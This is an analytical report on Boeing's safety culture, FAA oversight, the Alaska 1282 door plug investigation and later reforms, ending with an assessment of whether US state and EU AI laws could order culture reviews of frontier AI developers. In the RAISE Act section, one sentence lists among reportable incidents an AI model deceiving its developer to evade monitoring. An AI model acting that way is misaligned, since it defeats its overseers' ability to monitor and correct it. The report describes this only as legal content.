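Boeing says it has detailed plans for each of the panel's recommendations, but has not published them item by item. Its web page lists actions it has taken in response. It gave more details in written answers after an April 2025 hearing, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Safety First* (2025). The table compares these accounts with some of the panel's main recommendations.

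| The panel's recommendation | What Boeing has reported |
|---|---|
| Finish moving ODA engineers to their new supervisors | Completed, with dozens of new senior managers |
| Rebuild human factors expertise | A chief engineer for human factors, and attention to the subject in major design reviews |
| Tell employees what became of their reports | E-mail updates and a personal dashboard in Speak Up |
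| Make investigations of safety reports more independent | A central team decides how to investigate each report, but Boeing does not mention excluding the employee's own managers |
| Extend the Aviation Safety Action Program to every site | The existing agreement in Washington state, and talks with the engineers' union |
| Assess how business decisions affect safety | No specific action |
| Give pilots' safety concerns a formal route to the top | No specific action |
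| Commission regular outside assessments of safety culture | No specific action, though Boeing surveyed all its employees itself |

Boeing has mostly reported training, simpler documents and better software, though it may have done more than it has made public. It has reported much less about changes that would let someone outside the chain of command see a concern or challenge a manager's decision. The main exception is the ODA reorganization. Boeing also reports that a growing share of unit members say in its surveys that they can work free from interference. This partly answers the panel's complaint that the company had no figures on its reforms, but Boeing has not published the percentages, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the 39 percent who perceived undue pressure in 2016.

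Progress on the harder recommendations was slow, as the Aviation Safety Action Program shows. Under the agreement in Washington state, an FAA representative sits on the committee that reviews certain safety reports from machinists. Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that he wanted the program extended throughout the workforce. Ten months later Boeing was still "considering" similar programs elsewhere. Cantwell cited press reports that Boeing, in talks with the engineers' union, wanted to control which information reached the FAA, and asked whether this was part of a healthy safety culture. Boeing did not answer directly, but described Speak Up and noted that it would soon have to send the FAA an anonymized summary of employee reports every six months. The FAA would learn much less from such a summary than from a seat on the committee.

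Accounts also differed on who had written the plan. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts said he had heard that the unions had little part in it. Whitaker believed Boeing had consulted them, but he had no specific information. Ortberg later said that many parts of the plan came from employees, who had submitted more than 26,000 ideas. Markey's and Ortberg's accounts could both be true, since a company can collect thousands of suggestions from employees without negotiating with their unions. The distinction mattered to the panel, which had wanted unions to help write the SMS documents.

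### Safety management becomes compulsory

On April 26, 2024, the FAA published the rule on manufacturers' safety management systems that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act, and it took effect on May 28. Existing manufacturers had until November 28, 2024, to submit an implementation plan, and have until May 28, 2027, to put the system fully in place. That final deadline is more than 11 years after Boeing pledged such a system in its settlement with the FAA. Boeing submitted its plan early, and Ortberg said in April 2025 that he hoped to have the system running by that October.

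The main change for Boeing was in enforcement. Whitaker told the Senate Commerce Committee that when the company's SMS was voluntary, the FAA had no mandatory standards to judge it by. Under the new rule, employees must have a confidential way to report hazards and propose improvements "without concern of reprisal". If Boeing lacks one, it is now violating a regulation, whereas before 2024 it would only have fallen short of good practice.

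Cantwell worried that FAA inspectors would treat the rule as a checklist, confirming that Boeing had done the five things it promised without asking whether the system worked. Whitaker replied that inspectors in the factories would closely monitor the system's introduction, and that the system had to address the disconnect the panel had described between leaders and employees. Cantwell's concern is serious because finding out whether people trust a reporting channel takes much longer than confirming that it exists, and the panel had already doubted that the FAA had the expertise to oversee Boeing's SMS.

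### The Inspector General's audit of the FAA

In October 2024, the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General published evidence for that doubt in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The office audits the department, which includes the FAA. Congressional leaders had requested the audit in 2021 and 2022, and the work ran from July 2022 to August 2024. The auditors analyzed FAA records of inspections and violations for the three years to September 2023. They also interviewed FAA managers and inspectors, visited the 737 and 787 assembly lines, and met Boeing, Spirit, the engineers' union and people who had filed complaints. Unlike the panel, they were able to quantify their findings, and they published the figures.

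They concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. The agency had done more than 300 audits in three years, when its policy required only 54, but it had no system for deciding what to audit. Inspectors chose subjects based on their experience and what was happening on the factory floor, usually during the first shift on weekdays. Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which take place only on other shifts. The FAA kept no complete record of which ones it had checked.

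Inspectors also tended to treat each fault as a separate event. They recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classified only three as systemic, the only kind for which Boeing had to look for a root cause. One inspector called a fault isolated even though it was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

Similar gaps affected the 787. A manufacturer is supposed to perform a first article inspection, which tests whether a production process can make a part that matches the design. Boeing and its suppliers had evidence of a completed inspection for only one of the aircraft's seven fuselage sections, which was also the only section without reported manufacturing errors. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed that the other inspections had failed or were missing.

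According to the audit, Boeing told the FAA that the root cause of repeated violations at one supplier included "institutionalized inertia" and a "legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, along with corrective actions that changed how people inspected the work but did not address the mindset.

The FAA had also audited Boeing's SMS just once, in June 2021, when it found no violations and suggested a few improvements. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA's habit of reacting to events probably contributed to its failure to spot the weaknesses the panel identified. The office also found that violations recorded in Boeing's quality system did not pass into the SMS, although the 2015 settlement had called for an integrated system for learning from violations.

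The figures on undue pressure are the most troubling for unit members. Boeing had reported 34 allegations to the FAA. The agency had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing now took at most seven days to notify the FAA, compared with an earlier average of almost six months, but it still left out details the agency needed. An engineer who reported pressure could therefore expect to wait about 11 months for an outcome, and might go through a pay review in the meantime.

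The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them, with target dates from March 2025 to March 2028. By September 30, 2025, for example, the FAA was to set up regular evaluations of Boeing's SMS and specific, measurable criteria for returning delegated authority to the company. The Inspector General's office keeps each recommendation open until the FAA completes the promised action.

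### The missing record on the 53 recommendations

Nothing comparable has been published for the panel's recommendations. On September 5, 2024, the FAA said in a short statement that it agreed with all 53, including the nine addressed wholly or partly to the agency. It said it was tracking the completion of each one, but gave no dates and did not explain what would count as completion.

The FAA rejected nothing, so it had no rejections to explain in public. It owed Congress a progress report by February 26, 2025, including the Administrator's conclusion on whether Boeing could safely and reliably perform its delegated functions. There is no public record that the FAA delivered this report. As of June 2026, it was not on *Reports to Congress*, the FAA's online list of legally required reports. The FAA may still have met the deadline, since the list may be incomplete. Section 103 did not require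 publication, so the committees may have received the report privately.

The public therefore does not know whether the Administrator reached a conclusion about Boeing's fitness for delegated work, or what it was. Neither the FAA nor Boeing has published how many of the 53 recommendations the FAA has closed. Boeing's July 2026 page describes actions but does not match them to particular recommendations.

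There may be good reasons to keep some of this private, since a full progress report could contain proprietary information or identify unit members who had complained. But a table showing whether each recommendation is open or closed would reveal very little such information, and the FAA could publish one without waiting for Congress to ask.

The Inspector General's audit suggests that outsiders should not assume the tracking is sound. When the auditors asked for the FAA's criteria for returning delegated authority, officials said criteria existed but could not produce them. A joint FAA and Boeing team made recommendations on supplier oversight in 2014, and ten years later the FAA had not resolved them because no policy required it to respond formally. If the FAA has closed any of the panel's vaguer recommendations, outsiders cannot tell what evidence it accepted.

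The FAA's progress on the seven recommendations addressed to it is just as hard to track. The best public evidence is Whitaker's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2024, *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan*. He said the FAA was revising its agency-wide safety management program and that he and his deputy would join the committee in charge of it. He also said the agency had commissioned an independent analysis of possible reforms to quality control and delegation. He did not connect these steps to specific recommendations.

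### Delegated authority, the panel and the accident

The FAA's December 2024 list of its actions on Boeing includes no new limit on the company's ODA. Before the panel first met, the agency had taken back one delegated function, the issuing of airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. It did so for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and the 787 in February 2022, and it kept both restrictions throughout 2024. The panel had not recommended further limits, so adding none was consistent with its advice. But section 103 expressly allowed the FAA to restrict the ODA because of the panel's findings on culture, and there is no sign that it did.

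In August 2023, while the panel was still interviewing or analyzing its evidence, some FAA managers asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates for both aircraft again. The official who drafted the request said aircraft quality had steadily improved. The DOT Office of Inspector General checked this against the FAA's own inspections of finished 737s and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by about 0.09 a month, or nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become more thorough over that time, but the figures don't support the claim of improvement. The managers also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not approved the request when the door plug blew out in January 2024.

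Most of the pressure on Boeing in 2024 came from that accident. Before the panel reported, the FAA had already grounded 171 aircraft, capped 737 MAX production, opened an investigation and started the special audit. The audit and the accident would probably have led the FAA to order some kind of plan even without the panel. Without the accident, Boeing would have received a critical report that it had no legal duty to answer. The FAA imposed the production cap in response to the accident, and Whitaker told senators that the cap gave the agency a way to make sure Boeing carried out the plan.

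The panel mainly affected what went into the plan. An audit of factory work would probably not have led Boeing to appoint a chief engineer for human factors or to finish moving ODA engineers to new supervisors, since neither has much to do with missing bolts. The panel's influence on the broader talk of culture is harder to isolate, because Whitaker had visited the 737 factory two weeks before the panel reported, and workers there told him much the same thing, that production had been the driving force. Congress had ordered the rule on safety management systems in 2020, so neither the panel nor the accident prompted it.

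The FAA still had one routine chance to act on the panel's findings, because Boeing's ODA would soon expire. Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2025 that the former head of the FAA office overseeing Boeing had extended the ODA for only three years, so that Boeing would have to show progress before getting a longer term.

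## What later investigations and decisions showed, March 2025 to December 2026

In a September 2025 statement, the FAA (2025) said it had renewed Boeing's ODA that May for another three years, effective June 1. The agency mentioned the renewal only as background and gave no reason for its length, so it is unclear whether the panel's findings influenced the decision. The next renewal is due in 2028.

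In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished investigating the January 2024 door plug accident. It found fault with both Boeing and the FAA and asked for a second expert panel on Boeing's safety culture.

### The door plug accident

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, on January 5, 2024, bound for Ontario, California, with 177 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 9 delivered three months earlier. About six minutes into the flight, as it climbed through 14,830 feet, the left side of the cabin lost a door plug, a panel that closes off an emergency exit the airline does not need. The opening was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Escaping air sucked out passengers' belongings, and the cockpit door swung open and injured a flight attendant. Seven passengers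 also had minor injuries. The pilots put on oxygen masks and landed safely back in Portland.

The plug was found in a Portland neighborhood two days later. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that the four bolts meant to keep the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug crept up by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, until it cleared the fittings that held it in place. A routine preflight inspection would not have revealed the movement.

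On September 18, 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, someone removed the bolts and opened the plug so that workers could repair rivets beside it. Someone closed it the next day without putting the bolts back. Opening a door plug was an unusual job, and nobody with experience of it was on duty at either time. Boeing's procedures required a removal record listing the parts taken off and the tasks and inspections needed to reinstall them. Nobody created one, so no inspector checked the closed plug. A separate procedure for postponed work might have given staff another chance to notice the missing bolts, but they applied it incorrectly.

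None of the workers on duty said they knew who had opened the plug. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the parts removal process consistently, rather than one mechanic's carelessness. The written instruction for that process was hard to use, and records showed that Boeing had had trouble with it for at least ten years. Boeing had tried to fix the problems and the FAA had accepted the fixes, but the problems persisted.

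The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. Inspectors could not reliably identify recurring faults using the FAA's systems for surveillance, audit planning and record keeping. The Inspector General had found a similar problem in October 2024. Among other things, the NTSB told the FAA to keep audit records for more than five years and give inspectors access to them.

### Boeing's safety system before the accident

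In its press release on the findings, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB wrote that Boeing's voluntary SMS was "inadequate" in the two years before the accident. The final report used milder wording, describing the SMS as an "immature program" that lacked formal FAA oversight and did not identify the risk in advance.

"Immature" is probably the better word, because Boeing's senior leaders already knew about part of the problem, including trouble with both on-the-job training and the parts removal instruction. Boeing had started a formal risk assessment of each by the time the accident aircraft was in the factory, but finished neither soon enough to stop the aircraft from leaving without its bolts.

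The FAA adviser who helped Boeing set up its safety management system (SMS) thought the company had done well, and the FAA accepted the system because the necessary processes existed on paper. The agency had not begun regular surveillance of the system because the program was voluntary. The FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet received SMS training and did not know what their oversight duties would be. These interviews support the panel's doubts about whether the agency could oversee the system.

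The NTSB also interviewed production workers about safety culture. None could explain what an SMS was or what Boeing's safety policy required, and most took "safety culture" to mean avoiding injuries at work. Several were comfortable taking concerns to their managers and fairly confident that they would be heard, but others feared being labeled troublemakers or facing reprisals. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most considered it a normal part of the job, and nobody reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities.

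These were only a few people in a very large workforce, so the NTSB designed a safety culture survey for Boeing employees and planned to launch it on October 1, 2024. The machinists' union went on strike about two weeks before that date. The NTSB postponed the survey until at least mid-January because angry or anxious strikers might have answered differently from people at work. The strike lasted seven weeks and nearly halted production. In December the NTSB canceled the survey on the grounds that the answers would no longer describe the factory as it had been in September 2023.

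That was a reasonable decision for an agency whose job was to explain an accident. But it meant that the NTSB could not assess Boeing's safety culture at all, as the agency acknowledged in its report. De Luis had told senators that cultural failures caused the near-fatal accident as well as the two crashes. The NTSB neither confirmed nor rejected this, but it did observe that a climate of fear would make anyone who knew more about the door plug less likely to come forward.

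### The call for a second panel

Boeing now had to build a compulsory SMS and connect it to its quality management system. The NTSB concluded that for this to succeed, "accurate and ongoing data about its safety culture is needed". It recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to conduct a comprehensive review of the culture, and that the findings be used to improve both systems. The NTSB's investigation page, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, lists this as A-25-22, one of 19 new recommendations. It covers Boeing's airliner division but does not set a deadline, specify who should sit on the panel or require publication.

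The NTSB treated the 2024 panel as a credible source, quoting it on the "disconnect" and on employees' distrust of the reporting systems. It also said that the panel had focused on Boeing's ODA unit, which somewhat understates the panel's work, since it had interviewed production workers too. The NTSB suggested that the panel could apply its methodology to the production lines, but section 103 had dissolved the panel when it submitted its report. For a second review, the FAA would have to appoint new members and settle new terms, because the voting rules, the right to unredacted records and the five-day deadline for publication had applied only to the first panel.

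The method does not suit the purpose especially well either. The 2024 panel collected very little numerical data, so repeating its work would not show whether fear of retaliation had become more or less common. A single review also does not produce ongoing data. The NTSB partly recognized this, noting that the team of FAA specialists already reviewing Boeing's progress had an opportunity to keep assessing the culture as the SMS developed. Those assessments would supply regular information, but it would come from the FAA, whose own oversight the NTSB had just named as a contributing cause.

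The FAA's response that day was noncommittal. According to CBS News' *"Multiple system failures" led to door plug flying off Alaska Airlines flight*, the agency said it took the recommendations seriously, would carefully evaluate them, and had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing since the accident. By early December 2026 it had not publicly announced a second panel, and it does not appear to have publicly accepted or declined the recommendation.

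The NTSB cannot require the FAA to follow its recommendations. In 2011 it asked the FAA to make airlines train pilots to communicate while wearing oxygen masks. The FAA issued guidance but declined to require the training, and in 2018 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". Six years later, the pilots of flight 1282 took off their masks, did not complete the steps that would have restored their ordinary microphones, and could not hear each other or air traffic control over the noise. They had never practiced the procedure in a 737 MAX simulator.

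The FAA may regard its own monitoring as a substitute for the panel. In September 2025 it said its inspectors would observe Boeing's safety culture and make sure employees could report problems without fear of retribution, but it did not explain how an inspector would establish this. An employee who is afraid to tell a manager about a problem may be no more willing to tell an inspector in front of that manager.

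### Pressure on a unit member

The most specific allegation of interference since the panel's report came in a penalty case. On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It cited hundreds of breaches of quality requirements at Boeing's Renton factory and Spirit AeroSystems' Wichita factory. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates.

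The FAA also found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The agency did not say whether the member gave in, how it learned of the incident, or whether the employee was a supervisor. The employee's rank matters because the 2020 Act's penalty for interfering with unit members applies only to supervisors.

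The incident took place while the panel was at work or shortly before it reported, and after Boeing's 2021 reorganization of the ODA. It is consistent with the panel's view that the change had reduced opportunities for interference without ending them. It also shows a limit of the reform. Moving a unit member to a different supervisor makes it harder for a manager on the aircraft program to cut that person's pay, but it does not stop someone with an aircraft to deliver from pressuring them in person.

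In a similar case in August 2020, the FAA (2020) had proposed $1.25 million in penalties over allegations that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on the people who acted for the agency there. Most of that sum concerned the way Boeing had structured its ODA. Two cases five years apart cannot show how common the pressure was, because they include only what came to the FAA's attention.

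Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to its 2024 safety and quality plan (Michigan Public, 2025). It paid the full $3.1 million in January 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, wrote that neither Boeing nor the FAA announced the payment, which became public only when Reuters reported it that September. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority. Boeing's revenue in 2025 was $89.5 billion, or about $3.1 million every 18 minutes.

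### The return of airworthiness certificates

Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA announced that it would again let Boeing issue some of the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks.

The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, and the door plug accident partly supports that argument. The FAA was issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2023, so it must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with its bolts missing. An inspector near the plug on September 19 would have had a much better chance of preventing the accident than one who saw the finished cabin weeks later.

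On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both aircraft from July 20. Over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA, 2026). The comparison is sensible because the same factories were building the same aircraft throughout, so if Boeing's staff had been more lenient than the FAA's, the findings should have differed. This is better evidence than FAA managers had for their request in August 2023.

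The comparison also has weaknesses. Everyone involved knew whether it was Boeing's week or the FAA's, and Boeing had every reason to be careful while it was trying to win back the authority. The FAA published no figures, and did not define "comparable" or explain who had made the findings. Neither announcement included the measurable criteria the FAA had promised the Inspector General by September 30, 2025.

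Boeing never lost its ODA, and the authority to issue these certificates is only one part of it. While the FAA issued the certificates, Boeing's unit members kept making other findings for the government, including whether new designs met the safety rules. The July 2026 decision therefore returned one function at the end of the production line. It was not the judgment of Boeing's overall fitness for delegated work that Congress had asked the Administrator to make in section 103.

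The FAA has recently done more of the design review itself. When it approved the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Those areas would have included MCAS, whose certification the agency had left to Boeing.

### The production cap and a new audit

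After the door plug accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors extensively reviewed Boeing's production lines. Boeing still had to go through an FAA review before the next increase, although some reports describe the October change as lifting the cap. Boeing completed that review in May 2026, which cleared the way for 47 a month, according to a Seattle Times article carried by AviationPros.

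Ortberg said that Boeing had tested its system at the higher rate before the final review, and that it would take a few months to build 47 aircraft a month consistently. He eventually wants to reach 63. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 a month at Renton, but he said it could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes", and so was opening another line in Everett. The panel had looked for evidence that Boeing put safety ahead of other goals and had not found it. Ortberg telling investors that safety procedures limit a factory's output is a modest example of such evidence, although a company with more than 6,200 aircraft on order would also want a new line to increase production.

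In November 2026 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General announced another audit of the FAA's oversight. It covers Boeing, other aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German news site airliners.de in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). The auditors will examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers. They will also look at how the agency checks manufacturers' systems for monitoring the quality of suppliers' work in the United States and abroad.

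Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) noted that the audit began while the FAA was returning authority to Boeing and the company was struggling to raise 737 MAX production, which is awkward timing for the agency. The audit may show whether the FAA can now recognize a recurring fault, which it could not do before the accident. Its reported scope is the FAA's work on production and suppliers, so it is unlikely to establish whether Boeing engineers are still afraid to speak up.

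### Measures of Boeing's culture since 2024

Boeing has published two kinds of figures that bear on its culture: how many reports employees make, and how they answer staff surveys.

The number of reports made through Speak Up has risen steeply. The 500 percent increase that de Luis did not know how to interpret comes from Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024), which compares the first two months of 2024 with the same months of 2023. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gave a 220 percent increase in yearly volume. Boeing published these percentages without the number of reports behind them, and the two figures may partly count the same surge.

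An increase like this is ambiguous because the number of reports depends on both how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. Suppose employees notice 1,000 problems in a year and report 10 percent of them, or 100. A 220 percent increase brings the total to 320 reports. Employees might have noticed the same 1,000 problems and reported 32 percent of them, in which case trust has grown a great deal. They might equally have noticed 3,200 problems and still reported 10 percent. *The Daily Boeing* (2024), from the news site AirInsight, asked whether the early figures reflected a change in culture or a rash of concerns after the accident.

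There are reasons to favor the more hopeful reading, since Boeing had improved Speak Up and encouraged employees to use it, and it is hard to believe that the factories suddenly had several times as many faults. But reports may also have risen because an accident makes people look harder and worry more, an effect that can fade. To separate the explanations, Boeing would need to compare the reports with an independent count of faults, such as inspection results. If inspectors were finding fewer faults while employees reported more, greater willingness to report would be the likely reason. Boeing and the FAA have such data but have not published it.

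Figures from Boeing's ethics office are fuller but less relevant, because they cover misconduct of every sort. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) reports 6,865 contacts in the year to October 2025, including 4,624 requests for an investigation, and a substantiation rate of 42 percent. The headline figures do not separate complaints of retaliation, and neither Boeing nor the FAA appears to publish a yearly count of such complaints. A count would have the same ambiguity as the Speak Up figures, since frightened people do not complain about retaliation either, but the outcomes of the complaints would be worth knowing.

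The surveys are more recent. Boeing asked employees about its culture in February 2025 and again that November.

| Boeing's staff surveys | February 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proud to work at Boeing | 67% | 79% |
| Feel engaged | 68% | 76% |
| Feel that their contributions are recognized and valued | 61% | 68% |

Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reported that answers had improved on every question the company repeated. Two months later, Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) cited the rise in pride as evidence of "measurable improvement" in the company's culture.

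The improvement in morale is probably real, but the first survey came only about three months after the end of a seven-week strike, so some recovery was likely whatever Boeing did. Morale is also different from safety culture, since an engineer can be proud of the company and still think it unwise to hold up a delivery. Boeing reported no result on whether employees feel safe raising concerns or expect action when they do. The weak points it did report are closer to the panel's subject. Employees wanted leaders to visit the factory floor and offices more often, listen to their teams and act on what they heard.

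The best evidence that the culture has changed comes from the NTSB. After the accident, Boeing stopped work for meetings at which production workers could describe their problems. Managers learned more about the ineffective training and the confusing parts removal process, and used this in the company's risk assessments, which is what Reason meant by a learning culture. The NTSB cautioned that large meetings favor dominant personalities, and that Boeing also needed to talk to people in small groups or alone.

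The evidence on production quality is stronger. It includes two reviews before production increases and an eight-month comparison of the weeks when Boeing issued airworthiness certificates with the weeks when the FAA did, although outsiders have to rely on the FAA's account of the results. Consistent quality may also be some indirect evidence about culture, because a factory where people hide mistakes should not be able to sustain it for long. But a company can also improve quality by checking more, and Boeing has been doing so under unusual supervision. It carried out 475 new unannounced product audits in 2025, while the FAA kept extra inspectors in its factories and limited production. According to the NTSB, the six indicators that Boeing and the FAA now watch were among many that Boeing already tracked before the accident, and Boeing only later tied them to risk and corrective action.

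On the public evidence, Boeing has probably become better at building aircraft, but whether its engineers and mechanics are less afraid is still unknown. One could get better or worse without the other as production rises and the FAA's attention moves elsewhere. Employees told the panel they expected the company to go back to its old ways when that happened.

A direct measurement would not be difficult. Boeing asked its unit members about undue pressure in 2016, and 35 percent of Boeing employees in a 2021 FAA survey raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. Neither Boeing nor the FAA has published a comparable figure since the panel's report.

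## Whether existing AI laws could order a culture review

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union, and no US federal AI law, lets a government send outside experts into a company to review its safety culture. Several of these laws contain parts of such a power. How close each comes depends on who could order a review, what event would permit it, whether the reviewers could compel records and interviews, and what the authority could withhold or withdraw afterwards.

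### Which companies the laws cover

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number.

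New York originally combined the same threshold with a second one, $100 million in computing costs, but its final law follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In both states the heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. EU law presumes that models above it pose "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers.

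### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

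Nobody can order a culture review under California's SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the law does not authorize it to enter a company or question the staff. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to face that penalty. California does not license frontier models, so it has no license to revoke.

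The closest thing to a culture review would be an investigation by the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and witnesses under California's general law on state investigations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its safety team will approve every release, and employees report that executives have been skipping that step. The Attorney General could obtain relevant messages and question the people involved. Investigators would probably learn a good deal about the company's culture, but what they learned would matter only as evidence that the company had broken its framework. If the company had never promised that approval, the Attorney General would have much less to investigate.

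SB 53 does regulate one part of culture directly. It forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. Boeing's employees had complained to the panel about a lack of feedback on their reports. But employees may not trust an anonymous channel, as happened at Boeing, and SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether they do.

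### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the legislature's original bill was not specific enough, and amendments brought it closer to SB 53. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office enforces some provisions and the state's Attorney General enforces others, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

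Large developers must register with the office by the day the law takes effect. Registration identifies the developers but does not depend on any judgment of how well they are run. On November 17 the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). She can already subpoena records and testimony when she investigates persistent illegality by a business, so New York could conduct the same kind of investigation as California, and would also need to suspect a violation first. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

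The events developers must report are about models. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, they include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to report that half its safety team had resigned, or that a manager had punished someone for delaying a release.

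New York's rulemaking power is the most promising route to a culture review in either state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad. The office might require developers to submit evidence that their internal governance works, which could include staff surveys. A rule that sent a panel into the company to interview employees would be much easier to challenge in court, because the office's rules have to implement the Act, and the Act does not mention such a panel. The office is also very new, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

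### The audits that both states dropped

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits, which would have regularly brought someone into the company, but neither final law includes the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required large developers to have independent third parties audit them every year, according to a summary on the legislative tracking site LegiPlex. New York's bill originally required an annual independent audit too.

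It is unclear who got the audit removed from SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would oppose it unless it was amended. The analysis shows that business groups wanted changes, but not that they objected to the audit in particular.

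Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 7, 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this requirement is a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

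Even this audit is narrower than a culture review, because it checks whether the company follows its own framework. The auditor, whom the developer chooses, might confirm that a release committee met and its members signed the form, without asking whether any of them felt able to vote no.

Lawmakers could reasonably stop at disclosure and audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. Employees and prosecutors can cite a developer's public commitments against it. But the panel found that people did not understand or trust Boeing's written procedures, even though those procedures matched the official frameworks.

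### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU includes risk culture in its guidance for AI developers. It has also given its regulator the strongest sanctions, but these are only loosely connected to the guidance on risk culture.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent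 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

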